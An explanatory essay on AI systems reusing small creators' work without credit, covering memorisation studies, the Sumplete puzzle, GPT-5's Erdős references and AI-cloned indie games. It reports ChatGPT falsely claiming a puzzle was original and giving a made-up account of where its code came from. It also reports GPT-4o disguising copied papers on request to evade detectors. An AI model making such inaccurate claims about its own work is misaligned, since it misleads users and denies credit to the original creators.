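# How AI systems reuse small creators' work without credit

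## How AI systems reuse a work and lose its author's name

Generative AI systems produce text, images and code on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. People wrote most of that text. Many of them were small creators, meaning individuals or small teams who live on their own work or build a reputation on it, and who have little power to bargain with a technology company or sue one. AI systems now reproduce their puzzles, recipes, code and essays whole, summarise them or mix them with other people's work, often without credit. Credit here means naming the maker of a work where others encounter it, with or without a link.

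Suppose a bicycle mechanic runs a website by herself. She has worked out her own way of straightening a buckled wheel with two cable ties and a ruler, and she explains it in an article with her name at the top. Advertisements pay for the site, and some visitors buy her repair manual. Many people are in her position. Her article can reach an AI answer by three routes. A developer may put it in the training data, the material from which a model learns before anyone uses it. A chatbot may fetch the page when somebody asks about wheels, which engineers call retrieval. Or a user may paste the article into a chatbot and ask for a version of it. Her name is lost at a different point on each route, and it is much harder to restore on some routes than on others.

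### Learned in training

During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training, the model no longer uses the article itself, only the article's small effect on the weights, mixed with the effects of everything else. The mechanic's name was a few tokens at the top of a page, and the training procedure doesn't mark those tokens as the source of the paragraphs below them.

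Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that current models keep no record of which documents supported a given passage of output, and in general cannot recover that information. The paper reports no experiment, but this claim follows from how the models work. Researchers can estimate which training texts contributed to an output, but a chatbot's ordinary answer does not include such an estimate. If the user asks for references, the model may well generate ones that do not exist.

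A model's weights sometimes hold a text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The main cause is repetition in the training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this effect as the most widely corroborated result in the field and cites papers on it going back to 2019. According to a survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on data full of duplicates generated about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data with the duplicates removed.

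The cleanest recent test is *Hubble* (2025), for which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained their own models so that they could control the training data. They inserted book passages, biographies and other texts, randomly assigning each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Memorisation rose with the number of copies. At the same number of copies, it was weaker in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion, and the finished models had lost passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training. A commercial model is therefore unlikely to reproduce the mechanic's article verbatim, since the article exists on only one website and commercial models are trained on far more text than these were (15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3).

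Among real books, language models memorise famous ones far more than ordinary ones. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters through the book. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance has only about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. Even a 1% probability is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

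By that measure, the larger Llama 3.1 model could reproduce passages covering 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The model had trained on both books. Most of the 200 books had low figures like Kadrey's, but the model had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that it could regenerate nearly the whole text from the first few words.

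The Hubble experiment suggests that the number of copies of a text in the training data affects memorisation more than fame does. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, the smaller model memorised both about equally and the larger one showed only a slight difference. An unknown author whose article a hundred other sites have reposted may therefore be at greater risk of being copied than a better-known one whose text appears in only one place. If the reposting sites cut the byline, only one of those copies in the training data carries the author's name.

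Developers can also suppress verbatim copying. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models trained with a method that leaves selected tokens out of the learning signal so that the models do not memorize long exact sequences. Their recall of inserted book passages stayed at the baseline, even for passages that had appeared 128 times. This helps prevent copying but does not give authors credit. If anything, it makes reuse harder for the mechanic to find, because a reworded version of her method contains no matching sentence she could search for.

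Ideas and facts can survive such rewording. In another part of the Hubble study, the researchers trained models on paraphrased biographies of invented people, and the models could still supply the personal details when prompted with wording that was not in the training data. When the biographies were repeated many times and the prompt gave only the person's name, the larger model did this better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. However, training on paraphrased test questions did not help the models answer the originals. Still, if ten cycling blogs retell the mechanic's method in their own words, a model may learn the method well without learning who thought of it.

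Research papers can be used to test how accurately AI models name authors, since their authorship is on record. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the title and year of 9,108 papers in eight sciences and asked who wrote them. They scored each answer by adding up the wrong and missing names, then dividing by the number of different names in the real and generated lists combined. If Ames, Bell and Cole wrote a paper and the model answers "Ames and Dunn", one name is right, one is invented and two are missing, so the error rate is 75%. The rate was over 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer ones may do better, but error rates fell as citations rose in all three models and all eight fields.

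Most papers are at the low-citation end of that slope. The median paper in the full collection of 1.92 million, from which the sample came, had seven citations. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much smaller test of 100 computer science references generated by GPT-4.1. The model reproduced a reference nearly word for word only once the paper had about 1,200 citations.

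Models may still hold the names they fail to give. When Zhong and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice question instead of an open one, the results indicated that most failures were failures of recall and that the knowledge was still in the weights. This is of limited use to the mechanic, because someone would already have to suspect that the method was hers to include her name among the choices.

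*EconCausal* (2025) offers closer evidence on whether models can retain a finding without its source. Models taking the benchmark must say which way an effect ran in a published economics or finance study. In a side test, 19 models tried to identify the papers behind 68 of these items. Closed commercial models correctly gave the title, at least one author and the journal 22.7% of the time on average, compared with 0.6% for open-source models. Identifying the paper was not consistently linked to getting the effect right. The models may have absorbed the findings without retaining the authors' names, but they may equally have worked out the answers from general knowledge of economics. The mechanic faces the same uncertainty. A chatbot that describes her cable ties may be repeating her article or combining common knowledge about wheels, and she cannot find out which without access to the training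 data.

### Fetched for an answer

Crediting an author should be easy when a chatbot retrieves her work. A chatbot that fetches the mechanic's page gets the address and byline along with the text, so if her name is missing from the answer, the system dropped it after retrieving it. The operator can also keep a record of every page used in the answer.

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, list several ways citations can still go wrong. A system may cite a page that itself cites the original, so that a cycling magazine gets the link for its summary of the mechanic's article. It may also attach invented content to a real source, or invent the source. Mossel adds that the claims in an answer correspond imperfectly to the pages fetched for it, because the model writes from its weights as well as from the pages. The operator's record would recover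 the mechanic's name if it included her own page. If the system fetched only the magazine's summary, and the magazine never mentioned her, the record leads only to the magazine.

Systems of this sort have also reused whole research methods without credit. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research proposals and papers and look for earlier work that they resembled. Most came from a system that retrieved papers on a topic and then generated ideas. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the experts found a method that matched earlier work point for point or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the researchers behind the earlier work agreed. Including cases where those researchers could not be reached, the total was 18.

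The experts had instructions to presume plagiarism, and the earlier authors had some interest in confirming it, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, since the experts had limited time to search. We can't tell from the study whether the borrowed methods came from papers the system had fetched or from the model's training. The system's plagiarism check, which compared each proposal with similar papers, discarded only about 1% of proposals and missed the worst cases of copying.

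### Pasted in by a user

On the last route, the user can copy the instructions from the mechanic's article without her byline, ask a model to rewrite them and publish the result as his own. The model may never receive her name.

Some models will disguise copied work even when the request makes that purpose plain. To test plagiarism detectors, Gupta and Pruthi gave GPT-4o 480 research papers and told it to turn each into a new proposal, paraphrased skilfully enough to escape detection. GPT-4o complied. They had chosen it because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other model in their study, refused such requests. The detectors they tried, including the commercial service Turnitin, proved inadequate.

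This user could easily restore the name because he knows where he got the text. The chatbot company may also have the pasted article in its record of the conversation. The mechanic has neither his knowledge nor the company's records, so all she can do is notice the resemblance if she ever comes across the copy.

Users also lose track of sources in good faith. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember whether they made something with AI or without it. Psychologists had already found that people in brainstorming groups sometimes claim another person's idea without realising it. Mossel describes a less direct case in science. A researcher asks whether a chatbot's result is new, the chatbot reports that a search found nothing, and the researcher announces a discovery. Mossel calls the misattribution "laundered through the user", since the chatbot never claimed credit for the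 result and the researcher did ask whether it was new.

### What a creator can lose

Misattribution can take three forms. An answer may explain the mechanic's method without naming anyone. It may name the wrong maker, such as the magazine, the user or the AI system itself. Or it may credit her with something she never made, such as a tip that ruins wheels. Niimi gives a real example of the third form. Asked for papers on a technique for analysing customers, GPT-4.1 produced a reference to a nonexistent paper, combining the names of real researchers, part of a real title and a real journal. Of the 100 references in his main test, 17 matched no known paper and another 68 got some detail wrong.

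Besides credit by name, the mechanic may lose visits, income or control over the quality of what people read as her advice. These losses often occur together, but one can occur without the others. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes creators' financial interests from their social ones, such as building a following or a name for expertise. A blanket licence fee can pay a writer without identifying whose article was used in which answer, but it doesn't build the writer's reputation, because nobody becomes known as an expert through anonymous contributions.

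Readers may not visit a source even when an AI system credits it. Wührl and colleagues point out that a reader whose question has already been answered may see no reason to follow the link, and they cite reports of falling human traffic to original sites. With fewer visits, the mechanic shows fewer advertisements, sells fewer manuals and loses her sense of who is reading her work, even though the answer named her. A hobbyist who runs no advertisements and sells nothing might care only about being named. Someone whose name appears above a garbled version of her instructions might wish the system had left it off.

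A licence deal could replace some of the lost income, but that depends on bargaining power. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper group News Corp is worth $250 million over five years. They consider it inconceivable, for now, that blog owners and small newspapers could each negotiate with every large AI company.

### What credit is worth to the people who make things

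Creators often say that credit matters to them. In *What's a Name Worth?*, Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns (2013) tried to measure how much money photographers would give up to be credited. The experiments did not involve AI.

In the first experiment, 200 people whom they recruited online, mostly casual photographers, each entered a picture in a contest. They learned that 99 other pictures were competing for a prize of $1,000, and that a buyer might offer cash for their chance of winning it. Each then named the lowest price that he or she would accept. One group was selling the chance and nothing more. A second group learned that if they sold and the picture won, a major website would publish it without their name. For a third group, the website would publish it with the name. Someone who values publication or credit should accept less cash to get it. The second experiment repeated the design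 with 88 professionals and serious amateurs. After the researchers had excluded people who misunderstood the rules, the average asking prices were these:

| If the photographer sold and the picture won | Casual photographers | Professionals and serious amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | $177.35 | $440.25 |
| Publication without the name | $226.76 | $339.19 |
| Publication with the name | $132.28 | $234.79 |

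The professionals' asking price was $205.46 lower when they were offered credited publication than when they were offered no publication. They would be published only if they won, and on average they put their chance of winning at 49.5%, which was very optimistic in a field of 100. Sprigman and colleagues divided $205.46 by 49.5% to estimate that credited publication was worth about $415 to the professionals. The same calculation gave $106 for the casual group.

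Those figures combine the value of publication with the value of credit, and among the professionals the gap between publication with and without a name was not statistically significant. The groups were small. Participants learned afterwards that there were no real buyers, so the figures are asking prices, not income anyone gave up. The casual photographers asked for the most money when their work would be published without their name, which hints that anonymous publication can be worse than none, though this could also be chance.

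The third experiment better isolated the value of credit. A designer wanted to use a photograph in a contest entry, and each photographer set one price for use with credit and another for use without. Photographers who started with a right to credit asked for an average of $40.17 with credit and $54.94 without it, a difference of $14.77. Those who started without the right asked for $42.36 without credit and $38.75 with it, a difference of $3.61. Credit was therefore worth about four times as much to photographers who already had a right to it. Sprigman and colleagues took this as a reason for caution about giving every creator an automatic right to credit, because people who overvalue the right will turn down deals that would have suited both sides. A small creator whose article goes into a training set is in a different situation, because nobody has offered her either deal.

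Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Creative Commons, an organisation that writes free standard licences people can use to let others reuse their work. About 98% of those who chose its licences required credit, even though they were willing to give their work away, and in 2004 the organisation stopped offering versions without that condition.

### What the law protects

Copyright covers the expression in the mechanic's sentences, photographs and drawings, but not the method they explain. The United States statute expressly excludes ideas, procedures, systems and methods of operation, and the same principle lets anyone use the rules of a game or the bare steps of a recipe. Protection can extend somewhat beyond exact wording to other expressive elements, so a close paraphrase may still infringe. A chatbot that explains the cable-tie method in its own way probably does not infringe.

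Many countries also give authors moral rights, which protect their personal link to a work separately from their right to earn money from it. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has included a right to claim authorship since 1928. According to Sprigman and colleagues in 2013, this right never expires in France and Italy and authors there cannot waive it, while British authors can.

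American law gives a right to be credited only to the makers of certain works of visual art that exist as single objects or in limited editions. Other authors used to rely on trademark law, arguing that selling a work without its author's name misled buyers about where it came from. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2003 in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War, and Dastar copied the series, edited it and sold it on video as its own product. The court held that the "origin" of goods in trademark law means the producer of the physical tapes, not the person who created their content.

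A small American creator can therefore rely only on credit terms in a contract or licence, and on a separate rule against removing an author's name and licence terms from a copy of a work. The mechanic could use these if a company republished her article without her name. They would help her little if the company's chatbot only retold her method in new words. Moral rights in France would not help much either, because they also cover the article and not the idea.

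## Sumplete, the puzzle ChatGPT said it had invented

In early 2023 Daniel Tait, who made small web games in his spare time, asked ChatGPT to recommend puzzles for someone who liked Sudoku. He already knew everything on its list, so he asked it to invent one. Its fourth idea was a number puzzle called "Sum Delete", and he liked the look of it. He asked for a playable version and had one running in his browser 30 seconds later. He spent a few hours asking for new features and a better design, and ChatGPT then came up with the name Sumplete "with a little guidance". Tait (2023) told the story in a blog post on 3 March.

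Tait also wondered whether the puzzle was new, and ChatGPT told him it was. He passed this on to his readers and asked them to write to him if they had played anything similar.

Within days, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Created a Puzzle for Sudoku Lovers Called 'Sumplete'* reported that ChatGPT had apparently invented a rival to Wordle, the daily word game. Meanwhile, players were telling Tait about two older mobile games, Summer and Rullo. Giovanni Colantonio, a games journalist, suspected that such a simple puzzle already existed, and his team found Summer within minutes. His Digital Trends article, *ChatGPT 'invented' a game that already exists, then plagiarized itself*, reported that the developer RP Apps and Games had released it for Android in the summer of 2020, with the same rules.

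Crescentyr's *Rullo* is older still. It came out on the games website Kongregate on 20 July 2016, though some of the press dated it to 2019. Phone versions followed by March 2017. The rules had therefore been public for more than six years when ChatGPT presented them to Tait as its own.

### How the puzzle works

A Sumplete grid starts full of numbers, with a target for each row and column. The player deletes numbers until the ones left in every row and column add up to the target. In this solved example, a line runs through each deleted number:

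| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | ~~5~~ | 2 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 4 | ~~1~~ | 6 | 10 |
| Row 3 | ~~7~~ | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Column target | 7 | 8 | 12 | |

The solution starts with column 3, where the numbers already add up to 12, so all three stay. In column 2, only the 8 by itself makes 8, so the 5 and the 1 go. The player must then keep the 3 in row 1 to make 5 and the 4 in row 2 to make 10. Row 3 adds up to 12 without the 7, so the 7 goes too. Row 1 alone would not have shown which numbers to keep, since a player can make 5 there from either the 3 and the 2 or just the 5.

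Each number is either kept or deleted, so this 3×3 grid has 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of deletions. Only one meets all six targets.

### Where the rule came from

Two outlets traced all these games to an older paper puzzle. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Claimed It Invented a New Puzzle Game. The Truth Is Complicated* called Summer and Rullo mobile versions of Kakuro, the Japanese name for Cross Sums, and credited Cross Sums to Jacob Funk, a Canadian who worked for an American puzzle publisher. TechSpot made the same claim in a 10 March update that accused ChatGPT of lying about the game's originality.

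The rules of the games don't support it. A Kakuro grid starts with empty cells, and the player writes digits into them so that each run of cells adds up to its clue without repeating a digit. Two empty cells with a clue of 4, for example, must hold a 1 and a 3. Even Sumplete's *How to Play* page describes the game as a reversal of Kakuro, with players crossing numbers out instead of filling them in.

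Gizmodo's best evidence was Summer's page in the Google store, where RP Apps and Games names Kakuro as the basis of its game. Kakuro probably explains why Summer's rows and columns have to match a sum, but not why players delete numbers, the feature that makes Summer, Rullo and Sumplete the same game. Gizmodo also traced these games back through 19th-century Paris newspapers to the magic squares of ancient China, but links that distant would connect almost any two number puzzles.

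Still, someone who knew the older puzzles could have reached the rule without seeing Rullo. Sumplete's instructions also mention Hitori, a Japanese puzzle that starts with a full grid and has the player shade out numbers so that none repeats in a row or column. Replacing Hitori's ban on repeats with Kakuro's sums gives Sumplete. The task is also much like the subset-sum problem taught to computer science students, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. An anonymous source who worked in AI told Digital Trends that people had probably invented this game many times, and that a model asked for something new might well produce such "low-hanging fruit".

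Copying is also possible. Crescentyr's description of Rullo had been on a public web page since 2016, and the same wording appears with *rullo.js*, a free open-source package on npm. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on either, though it is unclear whether the package existed early enough. ChatGPT could not search the web in early March 2023, so anything it took from Rullo or Summer must have come from its training.

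Colantonio ran an informal test by asking ChatGPT, after an unproductive conversation, to code a game called Sumplete. He did not explain the rules, but it generated a working version of Tait's game. He concluded that ChatGPT had plagiarised itself, perhaps by drawing on Tait's conversation or blog post. This is unlikely, because a model's weights do not change as people chat with it, and only days had passed. More likely, a title beginning with "Sum" was enough for the model to produce the rule, perhaps because its training data included Rullo or Summer, or because the idea is obvious. Colantonio also seems to have mentioned Summer earlier in the conversation, which may have influenced the answer.

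OpenAI could search ChatGPT's training data for descriptions or code of the two games. If neither game was there, ChatGPT did not copy them. If either was, OpenAI could test whether it affected ChatGPT's answer by training a similar model without those pages and asking it for a new Sudoku-like puzzle a few thousand times. Outsiders could run a cheaper test by asking a model trained only on text from before July 2016 for such a puzzle. If it proposed the deletion rule, that would show that a model can find the rule without Rullo, though not that ChatGPT did. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about Sumplete but printed no reply.

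ChatGPT could have produced the game without copying an existing one, since all the parts were in well-known puzzles and combining them was a small step. But its claim to Tait that the game was new had no basis.

### What the earlier designers lost

The clearest loss is credit, as Sumplete's instructions in 2026 list Sudoku, Kakuro and Hitori as inspirations but not Rullo or Summer. The same three names appear on the *Sumplete* page that AARP, a large American organisation for older people, offers its members.

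Tait has since sold Sumplete and other games to a small studio, whose website, Hey, Good Game, lists him as Sumplete's founder. In an interview for Hey, Good Game's *Using AI To Make Web Game Hits like Sumplete* (2024), he said the sale had been "great for me financially", but did not give a price or say how much of it was for Sumplete. He named the games behind his others: an open-source copy of Wordle, which he turned into Mathler, and Waffle, a word game that came before his Crosswordle. He did not mention Summer or Rullo, although he had discussed both with Digital Trends the year before.

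It is unknown whether the designers also lost players or income. Akkad's *Rullo*, the iPhone version, is free but sells in-game extras, so losing players could cost money. Its makers would need download or sales figures from before and after March 2023 to show a loss. Those figures might even have risen, because the coverage introduced both games to people who had never heard of them. Neither Digital Trends nor Gizmodo quoted the designers.

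Other companies have reused the puzzle too, so any loss would be hard to attribute to ChatGPT. Easybrain's *Number Sums*, which has 29,000 ratings on the App Store, uses the same basic rule and adds coloured regions with sums of their own. In its App Store description, the puzzle "sounds simple but requires a lot of thinking", which is word for word what Crescentyr wrote about Rullo. Whoever wrote the Easybrain text had probably read Crescentyr's, directly or at second hand, but the page credits no earlier game. Copyright does not cover the rules of a game, so Crescentyr could do little about either company.

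Rullo has kept some recognition. A website for teachers offers a *Free Printable Rullo Puzzle Generator* and uses the name for the whole type of puzzle.

### What Tait wanted from ChatGPT

Tait was still impressed that ChatGPT could make an enjoyable game so quickly, but he complained to Digital Trends that it had "confidently told me that it had invented a new game". He thought OpenAI should train it to give such answers less confidently or not at all. He also wanted its answers to include the training sources behind them, and would have liked it to mention Summer or Rullo if either had inspired the idea.

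ChatGPT could not have reliably told Tait what inspired Sumplete, because a model keeps no record of its sources. When Colantonio asked whether its Sumplete code was original, it said it had written the code from rules he had described. He pointed out that he hadn't described any, and it apologised and gave a different explanation. Any inspiration it named to Tait would have been the same kind of guess, and it might have credited the wrong designer.

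A chatbot with web access can at least search for a game before calling it new, which requires no information about its own training. Colantonio's team found Summer in minutes.

### How often a model's new idea has an earlier author

Research papers are better than puzzles for finding a general answer, because experts know the earlier work and can ask its authors. Gupta and Pruthi found that 12 of 50 AI-written research documents used methods that were copied or heavily borrowed. They tried to give each expert familiar material. For 36 of the documents, the experts named 12 topics they knew well, all in language technology, and examined three new proposals on each. The other 14 were examples that two earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do.

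The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors about every document that scored 4 or 5. In four cases, the authors thought the expert had been too harsh and lowered the score by at least two points. After these changes, seven documents had a confirmed 5 and five had a confirmed 4. The experts judged only two of the 50 documents completely original.

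One of the published examples was a proposal for measuring how certain a language model is of an answer. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and two colleagues, but it used new vocabulary. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how closely each pair of answers agrees) had become a "resonance graph". Lin's team confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in the project that produced the proposal had missed it, probably because they were asked to rate its novelty and feasibility and not to look for a source.

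Software did no better at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi tested it on proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately disguised, each from a single known paper. Two language models identified the copying this often:

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source side by side | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of an academic database | 51.3% | 68.5% |
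| The proposal and whatever it remembered from training | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models could usually recognise copying when they had both documents, so the hard part was finding the right paper among millions. GPT-4o may have done better in the last row because it wrote the disguised versions. Turnitin and OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals they received. For the 12 documents that the experts had caught, OpenScholar suggested the true source of one and Turnitin of none.

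Text-matching software has even less to find in the output of newer models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had several models, including GPT-6-sol, write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Apart from the abstracts, the GPT papers shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals, so software that looks for matching sentences would not flag them, whether or not their ideas were new. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a contest whose entrants concentrated on the harder job of finding the source.

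It is hard to tell whether 24% is a high rate, because Gupta and Pruthi did not have experts check human-written proposals in the same way. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 1,136 human papers from 2026. An AI judge checked whether the problem, motivation, approach and research plan in each proposal and paper had appeared in earlier papers. The human papers repeated an earlier approach or plan many times more often than the AI proposals did.

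*IdeaTaste* warns against concluding that the AI proposals were more original. Some of the human papers continued the same group's earlier work, which raises the overlap without copying anyone else. The AI judge may also have missed disguised borrowing, as the models in the older study often did when they had to find the source themselves. Still, the *IdeaTaste* result makes it risky to apply the 24% figure, which came from 2024 models, to 2026 models.

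A match with earlier work doesn't prove copying either. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) tested models on 77 leading papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. For each paper, the models saw only the earlier work it had built on and had ten attempts to propose what came next. According to an AI judge, Claude Opus 4 proposed the published idea for 43% of the papers and Claude Sonnet 4 for 30%. Choosing the right earlier papers for the models reveals part of the answer, and some of the 77 may have circulated early enough to be in the training data. Even so, the results suggest that models can often reach a published idea by the same steps as its authors.

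Mossel is more critical and uses the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that arises from how models generate text, whatever the user intended. If many matches are rediscoveries, the term is too strong for them. The distinction matters less to the earlier author than it seems, because researchers are expected to cite a previous result even when they reached it independently. The author needs someone to look for the earlier work and report it accurately.

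Current models have trouble reporting whether an idea is new, and they now tend to make the opposite mistake to ChatGPT's in 2023, presenting new work as old. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested them on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. More often, models made a new question sound partly answered and overstated what related papers had established. This is also misattribution, because it credits researchers with findings they never made. When Zyskind supplied papers that had answered a question, the models recognised this in 88–100% of ordinary answers. Astra's rate of clear reporting rose from 8% to 95% when the model judged the question and checked each cited paper separately, and a fixed answer was then built from the results.

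### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, after a false start, a model's search for earlier work benefited the people who had done that work. The mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and left behind many unproved conjectures. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a list of them online, and at the end of that month it marked 685 of 1,105 problems as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that in practice "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

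Sellke announced on social media that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made a stronger claim. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes his post as saying that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

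The false claim that ChatGPT had invented Sumplete came from the chatbot itself. In the GPT-5 case, the model had found references, and Weil's post credited it with other people's proofs. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, therefore unfairly wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet as its own.

Mathematicians who had lost credit for solving these problems gained recognition from Bloom's correction. Their papers were so obscure that even Bloom, who runs the public list of problems, had missed them, and Sawhney and Sellke could now use the papers to update it. The two also reported published work that made notable progress on ten other problems. Bloom could settle the matter because he had the references and a public place to record them. Puzzle designers have no comparable list, so nobody could correct Sumplete's instructions in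 the same way.

AI models have since solved Erdős problems, again raising the question of whether someone had already done the work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts roughly 60 AI solutions, produced with little human help, for which nobody had identified comparable earlier work. For about 25 others, people found such work only afterwards. The paper also describes a study that used AI to screen 700 problems marked open. Of the 13 problems the study addressed, five had solutions that seemed new and eight had solutions already in the literature.

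*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives an example from January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. Number 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A search limited to research papers could easily miss an exam question, just as it would miss a puzzle on a games website.

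## Indie games copied with AI from a video clip

Daniel Tait did not know that Sumplete had predecessors when he published it. Other people have used AI to copy unfinished games on purpose, working from videos the developers had posted. Most of these developers were indies, who work alone or in small teams.

On 16 March 2026 Freya Holmér, a game developer and technical artist, posted a 50-second clip of a prototype and asked, "is this anything". The prototype was Tetris, the falling-block game, except that when a piece landed, the whole playing field turned 90 degrees towards the side where it landed. The clip had more than two million views on X within about a day. One X user replied that "this can be built into a game by tomorrow". According to PC Gamer's *After this game dev shared her prototype online* (2026), the same user posted a video of a working copy 4 hours and 39 minutes after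 Holmér's post.

In 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever*, Holmér says she saw up to four AI-built copies. At least one reached the mobile app stores. Their makers used vibecoding, which means telling an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do and letting the model write the code. Charlie Greenman, who made a version called Rotris, said it took him several prompts and roughly a day. 404 Media does not report whether he gave the model Holmér's clip or just described it. A description would probably have been enough, since Tetris is well known and the new rule fits in one sentence.

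The copiers took that rule, but they could not take Holmér's code because a video doesn't show it. 404 Media found that two of the copies lacked the finesse of her animations. The copiers also had no win or lose conditions to copy, because Holmér had not yet decided on them.

The first copier's video credited the idea only to "someone", although it was posted in reply to Holmér's own post, where anyone could see the idea was hers. Greenman told 404 Media that he had started from her prototype and saw no ethical problem with that. He asked whether every game with blocks was a copy of Tetris. Holmér had also built on Tetris, so she could hardly object to all borrowing. She objected that strangers had finished her idea before she could, with "no recourse on my end". She was probably right that she had no recourse, because copyright does not cover a game's rules.

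### Typing Room

The Japanese developer and YouTuber Kamaboko was making a typing game in the style of tower defence, a genre in which players hold off waves of attackers. Kotaku calls it Typing Room. Automaton's *AI-generated rip-off of unfinished Japanese indie game beats original to release* (2026) calls it Typing Magician, which is probably correct, since the copy's web address contains that name. Kamaboko posted the first progress video on 26 February 2026. Six days later, a game with the same title appeared on Unityroom, a Japanese site for free browser games.

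The uploader used the name Kamaboko Kōsatsu Kōsatsu but had no connection with Kamaboko. In a YouTube video, the uploader explained feeding Kamaboko's progress videos to an AI model and asking for a game with the same specifications. According to Kotaku, the prompts also included Kamaboko's published user manual. Automaton reports that the work took about two hours, while Kotaku reports two days. Both figures come from the uploader, who was boasting about how easy it had been.

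This copier had much more to work with than the one who copied Holmér. Kamaboko's videos covered planned features as well as finished ones, so together with the manual they came close to a full design. The copier also took the game's title and called the result a "complete rip-off of Kamaboko's project".

Kamaboko's name appeared in the uploader's username and in the copy's web address. This was worse than no credit, because a player who found the game on Unityroom could easily have mistaken it for Kamaboko's own work.

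The copy got almost 30,000 hits and appeared in Unityroom's "Popular New Releases". Developers can earn advertising money on the site, but neither outlet reports whether the copier did. Kotaku reported that Unityroom had left the copy up, which angered other Japanese developers. The copier described the copying as revenge for a fan game Kamaboko had once made with material from Pokémon and Palworld.

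### The copier and the model

A search for earlier games would have helped Tait, but not Holmér or Kamaboko, because their copiers already knew whose work they were using. They decided to copy it, and the model made that easy to do.

It is hard to say exactly how much less work it takes to copy a game with AI. 404 Media describes a Moldovan company, Midnight Works, as flooding console and phone game stores with clones. An anonymous former employee said its studios took a few months to make a "stripped down clone" of a popular game, even with generative AI "at every step". The company did not respond to 404 Media. Greenman needed only a day, but he was copying a much simpler game. The bigger change is that someone with no programming skill can now make a playable copy.

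AI companies could still train their models to refuse, or to ask about permission, when a user supplies another person's videos and asks for the same game, as the copier did in Kamaboko's case. If a user only asked for Tetris on a turning board, the model would have no such sign that the game was someone else's.

Refusals would also hinder people with better motives. Vittorio Romeo, a software engineer, was learning to program when he made Open Hexagon, a free imitation of Super Hexagon, a phone game he loved. He released it on PC before the original came out there. 404 Media quotes the original's creator, Terry Cavanagh, as saying he was "basically alright" with it, though a little upset about the timing.

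### Losing the first release

The copy was playable while Kamaboko's original was still unfinished. The same thing happened to Studio Bitdot, whose developer Nas posted a clip on 22 August 2026 of a game about finding one needle among five million pieces of hay. The clip went viral, and Nas had a page for the game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, within a week. *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?* (zukalous, 2026) reports that one imitator still released a full game first.

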